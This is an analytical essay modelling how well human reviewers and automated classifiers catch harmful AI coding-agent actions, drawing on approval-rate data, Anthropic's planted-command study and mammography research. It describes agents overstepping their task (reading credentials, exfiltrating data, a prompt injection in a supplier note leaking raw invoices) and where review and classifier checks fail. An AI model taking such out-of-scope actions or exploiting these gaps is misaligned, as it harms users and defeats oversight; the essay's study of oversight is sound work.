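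For the weak reviewer in the running example, a shift of 0.34 towards approval would cut the catch rate from 13.6% to 7.5% and the false-rejection rate from 3% to 1.3%. The experiment suggests that a change in the interface can noticeably alter which errors people make while their overall accuracy looks the same. However, participants were judging a puzzle, not whether to let an action run, so the experiment does not show that AI advice would cause this shift in the reviewer.

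*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used much larger samples, reanalysing about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When a person's own answer differed from the AI's, they rejected the AI's answer, meaning they didn't switch to it, in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. This gives a d′ of about 0.43.

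These people were worse at telling good advice from bad than the weak reviewer is at telling harmful actions from sound ones, and unlike that reviewer, they rejected far too much. The rates cover only the third of cases in which the person already disagreed with the AI, so they are weak evidence about errors that a person and an AI share. Across 16 sets of conditions in which the AI explained its answer, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in d′ or in readiness to accept advice.

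They also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. This person would side with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of the cases where it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than before. Nearly all the difference is in the criterion, because the second person accepts the AI's answer more often. This raises accuracy because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. The same leniency could be harmful in an approval step, where one wrong approval can do as much damage as hundreds of wrong rejections.

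Showing people more of the AI's working does not necessarily raise d′. In the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 150 missions, with advice from a system that was right 80% of the time. In some missions, a detailed display showed how the system had calculated its scores, so a careful participant could see when it had left out a relevant factor such as rain. The extra detail made decisions faster but did not make participants better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Letting them choose the level of detail did not help either, and they chose the detailed display in only 41% of missions.

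The research group's combined results from this task show that the detailed display improved accuracy, so the null result may not hold. But Tatasciore and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which more detail made people more willing to agree with the automation. A better display can therefore raise d′ without raising the catch rate. If the weak reviewer's d′ rose from 0.78 to 1.20 and the cut-off rose by the same 0.42, h would still be 13.6%, and the only benefit would be a fall in f from 3% to 1.1%.

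### When the curves have different widths

The calculations so far assume that impressions of harmful and sound actions vary equally. Impressions of harmful actions may well vary more, since a few of these actions are blatant and many look ordinary. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.5, and their mean is such that the weak reviewer still catches 13.6% of harmful actions with a false-rejection rate of 3%. Moving to a cut-off of 1.28, the best if impressions varied equally, would then raise h to only 24%, because many of the remaining harmful actions look harmless. V would fall from −0.24 to −0.58. The best single cut-off would be about 1.82, close to the present one, and review would still lose money.

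A single pair of h and f fits both versions, so a developer can't tell from it which is right. The developer can find out by asking reviewers to rate how dangerous each action looks, say on a scale of one to six, and calculating h and f at each cut-off. These points trace the ROC curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a reviewer shown one harmful and one harmless action picks out the harmful one, and it measures skill without assuming normal curves.

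Combining reviewers' rates also distorts d′. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one is suspicious (h = 93%, f = 31%) and the other is lenient (h = 31%, f = 0.6%). Their average rates are 62% and 16%, which give a d′ of only 1.3. Anthropic's figure has this weakness because each tester saw only one planted command. The d′ of 0.43 from the ten datasets also comes from combined rates, so it may be too low for a typical person.

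Measuring each reviewer separately takes many test actions. If a reviewer rejects 12 of 20 harmful actions and 6 of 200 sound ones, their estimated d′ is 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.8. If a reviewer catches every harmful action, d′ can't be calculated directly because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a catch to the number of catches and one to the number of harmful actions, so that 10 catches out of 10 count as 95.5%.

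### More than one kind of danger

Evidence that an agent's action is dangerous probably varies along more than one dimension, whereas *Beyond detection rate* introduces the theory with evidence that varies along only one. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players under time pressure approved or denied about 409,000 commands from a coding agent. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading cloud credentials. At any given false-rejection rate, d′ is therefore 0.8 higher for the obviously destructive commands than for those that went beyond the task.

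Some harmful commands even looked safer than harmless ones. Only 35% of players blocked `npm run analyze`, although the agent's log showed that the script behind it sent data to an outside server. 45% blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which only deleted old build files in the game. For this pair, d′ is about −0.25, so a player who became stricter would tend to block the harmless command before the harmful one.

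Players had only a short time for each command, and about a third of the commands were threats, so their overall miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary work. The reversal matters more because it shows that players were partly judging how alarming a command looked. Telling such a reviewer to be careful would probably make them reject `rm -rf dist/` more often. Showing the script's contents beside the approval button might help more, since the players who missed it had that information only in a log above the prompt.

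### When people disagree about what is harmful

To measure h and f, someone must first label each test action as harmful or sound. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone who applies the theory to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. Approval steps have the same difficulty, as the disagreement among Turan's three role-playing models suggests. One disputed command in the game, `cat ~/.zshrc`, displays a user's shell settings, and 45.9% of players approved it. It exposes secrets only if the user keeps them in that file. If the players who approved it kept no secrets there and the rest did, every player decided correctly for their own computer. A test that labelled the command harmful would still record a catch rate of 54%.

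Mistaken labels distort the measured catch rate, h, most when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, but the labeller also marks 10 sound actions as harmful. The strong reviewer rejects 9 of the harmful actions and, on average, 0.3 of the mislabelled ones. The measured h is then 9.3 out of 20, or 46.5%, instead of 90%. The measured false-rejection rate, f, stays at 3%, so the estimate of d′ falls from 3.16 to 1.79. If the labeller instead marked 5 of the harmful actions as sound, the measured h would still be about 90%, and f would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points.

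Disagreement about which commands are safe can also look like a difference in readiness to reject. A reviewer who objects to any command that reads personal files may apply that standard perfectly, yet seem too ready to reject if the test's labeller considers such commands safe. Asking the reviewer to be less suspicious would not resolve the disagreement, but agreeing on a written rule about personal files might. If the labeller and the reviewer share a misconception about what is safe, both h and f look better than they are.

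A developer can have several people label each test action, then report the disputed actions separately. Dropping them would make d′ look higher than it is in real use, because mostly easy cases would remain.

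## What permission prompts achieve when almost everything is approved

Claude Code users accept almost every permission prompt. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

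The 97% covers only the prompts that still appear. A user who has pre-approved test runs and file listings should see a riskier mix of prompts, and a careful user would reject more of them. But the figure also excludes people who have turned prompts off altogether, and they may be the least patient reviewers.

A classifier now answers many permission prompts in place of a person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode. People still answer prompts in manual mode, and in auto mode they take over when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

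### Four reviewers with the same approval rate

Very different reviewers can all have an approval share of 97%, where the approval share is 1 − [p·h + (1 − p)·f].

| Reviewer | p | h | f | Harmful actions approved per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with an error-prone agent | 3% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.1% | 90% | 2.9% | 1 |
| Weak | 0.1% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 8.6 |
| Reads nothing, rejects 3% at random | 0.1% | 3% | 3% | 9.7 |

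Someone who doesn't read the prompts may still reject some, because "No" in Claude Code is also a way to stop the agent and give it a new instruction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many rejections are probably meant to redirect the agent and have little to do with danger.

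Anthropic grants that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but automated reviewers, which process every command they receive, approve about as much. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can send actions that cross its sandbox boundary to a second agent for review (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI puts that reviewer's approval rate at around 99%. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the classifier in the code editor Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. These systems review a different mix of actions from Claude Code's users, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they do show that a reviewer can check every action and still approve nearly all of them.

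The 39% rejection rate for plans is somewhat better evidence of reflexive clicking, since it shows that users do object when they see a reason to. But users probably have more reason to object to plans than to commands. A plan covers a whole task, so it can differ from what the user wanted in many ways, and rejecting it is a normal step towards a better one. If a third of plans need changes and one command in a thousand does, a user who reviews both equally carefully would produce roughly this difference in rejection rates.

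### The planted-command study

For Anthropic's planted-command test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor's set-up replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

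Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers rejected. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

Because there were so many testers, the 13.6% is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. It is less clear what the 13.6% measures.

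Anthropic sells the alternative, and it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but Anthropic's choice of test may have favored the classifier, since a classifier with explicit rules against destructive commands should do best on "clearly dangerous" ones. A fairer comparison would also have included actions that are harmful because of facts only the user knows, such as which of two similar folders holds the only copy of the data.

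The testers were also not working on their own projects. If they approved a command that wiped the disk, they would lose nothing, whereas stopping to investigate would delay the task they were being paid for. In terms of the best criterion, their L was close to zero and their D was not, so approving everything was a sensible policy for them. A developer has much more reason to look closely at a command that would delete their own database. The testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, but probably not by enough to make up for having so little at stake. The 13.6% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for developers guarding their own work.

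The study doesn't give a false-rejection rate on the ordinary prompts for either the testers or the classifier. The classifier's 89% would be much less impressive if it also blocked half of those prompts, but the earlier figure of 0.4% on Anthropic's internal traffic suggests that it doesn't.

The 17% and the 5% come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have got there because they approved quickly, in which case they'd have been poor reviewers from the start. The drop from 17% to 5% would be good evidence that people get worse, whether from fatigue, habit or growing trust, if Anthropic placed the command at random and most testers got through similar numbers of prompts, but it doesn't report either detail.

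### Other measured catch rates

Two experiments on approval prompts measured h and f in the same people, and both found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's stated limits. Twenty volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They rejected 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%) and 10 of 120 sound ones (8.3%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

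Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a personal assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

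Some of the approvals in Yan's study were probably not mistakes. One overreaching action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants allowed it. Many people would welcome such a call even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, the catch rate is 68%.

Participants in both experiments had only to review requests, made just 12 or 18 decisions, and saw harmful requests often. Anthropic's testers also had coding to do, answered many more prompts, and saw only one dangerous command. A developer's workday is more like the testers' session in these ways, but its stakes are closer to those Yan's participants were asked to imagine. The true catch rate for ordinary users could be anywhere between 14% and 60%, and it surely varies with the action.

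Yan also found that people who ask for a prompt don't necessarily use it well. A different group of 35 participants first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When overreaching actions came up for approval, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among people whose approval was required for every action. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because the participants most opposed to a kind of action had set it to "never" and didn't see the prompt. Even so, the group with rules let through more overreach in total than the group without them, and a person had approved 90% of what got through.

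### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

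These are shares of flagged sessions, but a user cares about the share of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. The rate of serious harm would then be 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Auto mode has the lower rate only if the pipeline flags its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

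Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Those who switched to it may have had different projects or different access to production systems. Some actions in manual mode also run without a person approving them. With a broad allow-rule in place, a harmful Python command runs without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the command to the classifier. Some of the gap may therefore come from actions that nobody reviewed. The comparison is fair for a developer choosing between the two products as people actually configure them, but it is a poor measure of how well people review.

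### How far to trust the classifier's 89%

The classifier did worse on the 52 real overstepping actions in Anthropic's earlier test, missing 17% of them (95% confidence interval about 9% to 30%). Some of the 52 were found because an employee had rejected them, so this set can't show whether the classifier or a human reviewer is better.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistakenly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting the shared history, but the classifier sometimes treated those words as permission. Anthropic called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Later changes have probably helped, since the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a round of testing with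 the safety company Apollo Research.

An outside test found a much larger weakness. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and recorded the decisions of each agent's automatic checker. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the task's proper scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it, a d′ of only about 0.2. The checkers in Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively.

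The checkers had little chance of doing better, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the scope to each request, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the same out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% of the authorised ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.5. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated.

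The 89% therefore applies to commands that look dangerous to anyone. Other actions are wrong only because they conflict with a wish that the person who gave the task didn't state. That person knows about the wish, but a classifier doesn't. Anthropic's testers lacked this kind of knowledge because they were working in someone else's environment, and recognizing the planted commands as dangerous didn't require it.

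### The information value of a prompt

An answer to a prompt is useful if it changes what the principal should believe about the action, and then what the principal should do. For the weak reviewer in the running example, the chance that an approved action is harmful is, by Bayes' rule,

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] = 0.089%

and the chance that a rejected action is harmful is

ph / [ph + (1 − p)f] = 0.45%

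Before the prompt, the chance that an action was harmful was 0.100%. An approval barely lowers that chance, because the weak reviewer approves most harmful actions too. A rejection multiplies it by about 4.5, but 99.5% of rejected actions are still harmless.

Without the reviewer's answer, the principal should run the action if the chance of harm is below D/(L + D), about 0.2% here, and block it otherwise. The chance of harm is 0.1%, so the principal should run it. An approval doesn't change that choice, so all the prompt's benefit comes from rejections, which raise the chance of harm above 0.2% and make blocking the better choice.

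The information value of a prompt is the expected loss that a principal avoids by being able to act on the answer, before paying for the review. When the principal would otherwise run the action and a rejection is worth obeying, it is

information value = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·D

The information value is V plus the cost of the review, c. It is zero if the chance of harm stays below D/(L + D) even after a rejection, because the principal would then do best to ignore the answer.

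| Reviewer | h | f | Chance of harm after approval | Chance of harm after rejection | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 3% | 0.010% | 2.9% | 8.40 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.043% | 1.0% | 4.78 |
| Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt | 45% | 8.3% | 0.060% | 0.54% | 2.84 |
| Weak | 13.6% | 3% | 0.089% | 0.45% | 0.76 |
| Weak, after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.098% | 0.17% | 0 |

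A review costs 1 in the running example, so the weak reviewer's answer is worth less than the time it takes to give. The two rows from experiments are optimistic because they assume people would do as well when one request in a thousand is harmful as they did when 39% or 50% were. The row for a reviewer after 50 prompts assumes f stays at 3%. If f fell to 0.5% because the reviewer had become more lenient, a rejection would still raise the probability that the request is harmful to about 1%, and the information value would be 0.40.

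The table also shows how little an approval proves about whether an action was safe. Among 10,000 actions that the weak reviewer approved, about 8.9 should be harmful, compared with 10 among 10,000 actions that no one reviewed. For an approval to halve the risk, the reviewer must catch about half of all harmful actions. A manager or auditor who treats approval as evidence of safety therefore needs a measurement of what share of harmful actions the reviewer catches.

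### Why prompts tell reviewers so little

A prompt usually shows a command, but the harm comes from the command's effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered coding agents that lost, damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness.

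Human review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. One showed `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe how `cargo build`, which compiles a program, could run a dependency's malicious script and let it read the user's private login key, while the reviewer would see only the words `cargo build`.

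If a harmful build and a sound one produce the same prompt, the reviewer can't tell them apart from the prompt (d′ = 0), and a stricter reviewer would block both. The reviewer could open the script and check its dependencies, but this might take longer than running the build by hand.

These reports can't be used to estimate a catch rate, because people post about harm that happened and rarely about harm they prevented by rejecting a prompt. The 80 reports with automatic approval may also reflect how many people turn prompts off more than how dangerous it is to do so.

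Sometimes the missing evidence lies earlier in the task. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that must send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show more, with 20 people for each version of the prompt.

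| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

d′ rises from about 1.3 at the top of the table to 1.8 at the bottom, so the extra information improved people's judgement as well as making them stricter. Most of the gain came from giving people the facts. The further gain from spelling out the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. That is reasonable for a dozen requests, but a developer who gets hundreds a day may not spend the extra time.

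Developers who review code carefully also often approve agent actions without looking closely. Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 105 said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Yet 61% of these 105 often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among all respondents, 36% often let agents use the internet or connected tools without close review, the highest share for any type of action, and 21% did so even for reading passwords and other secrets.

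Code review and action approval differ in ways that could explain this. A code change stays on the screen, so a reviewer can see exactly what is different and check it later, while an approval prompt interrupts other work and requires the reviewer to predict what the action will do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny, perhaps because they are used to having something concrete to check.

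Developers who knew about the risks of agents were no more careful about approving their actions. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give their agents more freedom may also run into more trouble, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that a warning or a training course would be enough to make developers review closely.

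The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits. Approving a familiar command without close review can also be sensible, since a developer who has seen the same test command 50 times learns nothing by reading it again. The survey shows where attention is missing, but not how many harmful actions get through as a result.

Products can make the problem worse by treating past approvals as a guide to what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If a user approved ten requests out of fatigue and the tool turned those approvals into a standing permission, it would keep allowing similar actions without asking again.

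### Watching instead of approving

People who approve fewer individual actions may still oversee the agent in another way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* interprets this as a deliberate shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

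Users also appear to pay attention in logs from outside Anthropic. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back on the agent's response after about 46% of their prompts. Pushback was just as common in sessions where the agent wrote all the code.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that doesn't stop for approval does more in each turn, so the user has more to object to. If turns came to contain twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than before. Part of the move to automatic approval may also reflect the default, since Claude Code at the time asked about every action until the user changed the settings. And people who found the agent frustrating or alarming may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

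No one has measured what share of harmful actions these interruptions stop. The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues suggest that people interrupt mainly to keep the work on track. This is valuable, but an agent that is on track can still delete the wrong folder.

Watching can still be worth more than a weak prompt if the damage is reversible. In the file incidents that Zhong and colleagues studied, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where the timing was known, and 31% of the harms with a known outcome were easy to undo. If these shares were independent, users would have immediately noticed and easily repaired about a quarter of the harms, nearly twice the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. This estimate is rough because people who never notice a problem don't report it, which makes the 83% too high, and people who fix one in a minute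 rarely report it, which makes the 31% too low.

Developers can make more of an agent's actions easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and shows which files each command altered. The user reviews these changes once, at the end, instead of reviewing each command. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes.

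This doesn't work for a leaked password or a payment to the wrong account, because even noticing immediately is too late. The filesystem therefore still requires approval before an agent reads a sensitive file. The prompt names the file, such as the user's private login key, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess what a build command might do.

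## When the reviewer misses the same errors as the agent

In the value formula, h is the share of this agent's harmful actions that the reviewer rejects. A catch rate measured on other errors, such as planted commands, therefore overestimates h if the agent's own errors are harder to spot.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of planted errors but only 50% of the harmful actions the agent itself proposes. The reviewer also rejects 3% of sound actions. The other figures are the same as in the running example (p = 0.1%, L = 10,000, D = 20, c = 1).

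| | Predicted from the test (h = 90%) | On the agent's own errors (h = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved per 10,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Value of a check, V | +7.40 | +3.40 |
| Chance of harm after an approval | 0.010% | 0.052% |
| Base rates at which review is the best policy | 0.018% to 1.8% | 0.032% to 0.37% |

Review is still worthwhile, but five times as many harmful actions go ahead as expected from the test. Overestimating the reviewer's catch rate can also lead to the wrong policy. If 1% of some type of action is harmful, sending that type to a person looks like the better choice based on the test result, but blocking it is better given the reviewer's real catch rate.

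The formula needs no extra term for correlation, because a catch rate measured on a fair sample of the agent's own errors already reflects it.

### Difficulty functions

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. Separate teams wrote several versions of one program, hoping that when one version failed, another would work. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million test cases and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the mathematics that explains why.

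The same mathematics applies to an agent and its reviewer. Take a case x, such as a request to clean up old branches. Let a(x) be the chance that the agent proposes a harmful action in that case, and r(x) the chance that the reviewer approves it if so. These are difficulty functions: a(x) is how hard the case is for the agent, and r(x) how hard it is for the reviewer. If the two fail independently on any given case, the chance that both fail on x is a(x)r(x). Averaging over all cases, weighted by how often each comes up, gives

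joint failure = E[a·r] = E[a]·E[r] + Cov(a, r)

E means the average. The covariance, Cov(a, r), is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so the second step follows from its definition. If the covariance is zero, the agent and the reviewer fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the agent tend to be hard for the reviewer.

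Eckhardt and Lee worked out a special case in 1985. If two programs come from the same kind of team using the same methods, both have the same difficulty function, θ, and the covariance becomes the variance of θ. That variance is positive unless every case is equally hard. So even programs written by teams that never communicated will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because one program's failure is a sign that the case is hard.

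Littlewood and colleagues show how large this effect can be with an invented example that has five possible inputs and in which a typical program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail 0.003% of the time. In the example, both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, which can have different difficulty functions. The covariance can then be negative if what is hard for one program is easy for the other. A person checking a language model is closer to this situation than to Eckhardt and Lee's.

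Dividing the joint failure rate by E[a], which is the base rate p if each case leads to one action, gives the share of the agent's harmful actions that the reviewer approves:

1 − h = E[r] + Cov(a, r)/p

A test with errors planted evenly across cases measures E[r]. The covariance is divided by p, so even a tiny covariance matters when harmful actions are rare. In the example above, a covariance of 0.0004 raises the false-approval rate from 10% to 50%.

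### Easy and hard tasks

Two kinds of task are enough to produce those figures. Suppose an agent does 9,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions the agent proposes | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Share of harmful actions the reviewer misses | 5% | 55% | 50% |
| Harmful actions approved | 0.05 | 4.95 | 5 |

A test that plants errors evenly across tasks puts nine out of ten of them in easy tasks. The reviewer misses 5% of the errors in easy tasks and 55% of those in hard tasks, which is 10% overall (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%), so the developer measures a catch rate of 90%. But the agent makes nine out of ten of its own errors on hard tasks, where the reviewer catches 45%.

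If the agent made all ten errors on easy tasks instead, the covariance would be negative and the reviewer would catch 95% of them, more than predicted from the test. This could happen when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, such as the unstated rules behind most of the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues studied.

The mix of errors can also change when the agent improves. Suppose an earlier version made nine errors on easy tasks and nine on hard ones, and the reviewer caught 12.6 of the 18 on average, or 70%. The new version makes one error on easy tasks and still makes nine on hard ones, and the catch rate drops to 50% although the reviewer is as good as before. The agent makes 44% fewer errors, but the number the reviewer misses falls by only 7%, from 5.4 to 5.0. A developer who tracked only the catch rate might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

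### Hard cases and misleading advice in mammography

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines X-rays and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Computer-aided detection tools mark areas that might show cancer. These tools only advise, whereas an AI agent proposes an action, but in both cases a person is supposed to catch the machine's errors.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a reader who looks for cancers with the help of a computerised tool. They doubted that a reader who sees the tool's output fails independently of it, even on a given case, so they used separate miss rates for when the tool succeeds and when it fails. In their example, whose numbers are invented but realistic, 10% of cancers are difficult. Their figures imply that readers miss 16% of the cancers that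 the tool marks and 46% of those it doesn't.

They also calculated that improving the tool would help more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. Cutting its miss rate to a tenth on easy cancers would lower the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, even though these are much rarer.

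Strigini and colleagues point out two possible explanations for a gap like the one between 16% and 46%. The tool's failure to mark a cancer may mislead readers, or some cancers may be hard for both the tool and the readers to detect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need readers who judge the same X-rays without seeing the tool's output.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 readers who saw the detection tool's output with 19 who did not. The researchers chose 60 sets of X-rays, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the tool had missed. The table shows the share of cancer cases each group recalled for further tests.

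| Tool's output for the cancer | Readers with the output | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Readers who didn't see the tool's output found 90% of the cancers it marked correctly and 46% of those it left unmarked. The tool can't have influenced these readers, so the gap shows the effect of difficulty alone. Readers who saw the output found 21% of the unmarked cancers, a further drop that is consistent with automation bias.

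The experiment probably overestimates that bias. Alberdi and colleagues did not randomly assign readers to the groups, and the readers with the tool also did worse on correctly marked cancers, where it should have helped them. If that group was 9 percentage points weaker to begin with, the missing marks account for about 16 points of the 25-point gap. Experienced readers also judged six of the cancers practically invisible. With those six excluded, the recall rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the tool and 54% without it.

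The readers also had good reason to trust the tool. They had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that the new set was different. When a tool finds about 90% of cancers, an absence of marks is evidence that a patient is healthy. Readers with the tool also recalled fewer healthy patients (10% compared with 14%), though this difference was not statistically significant. Part of the effect may therefore reflect readers using a stricter criterion for recalling anyone, rather than a loss of skill.

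Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the bias could work. Readers may search less thoroughly when the tool marks nothing, or they may notice something suspicious and decide it must be harmless because the tool didn't mark it. A reviewer of agent actions could do either. Slowing the reviewer down might help if the search was hasty, but not if the reviewer noticed the problem and dismissed it.

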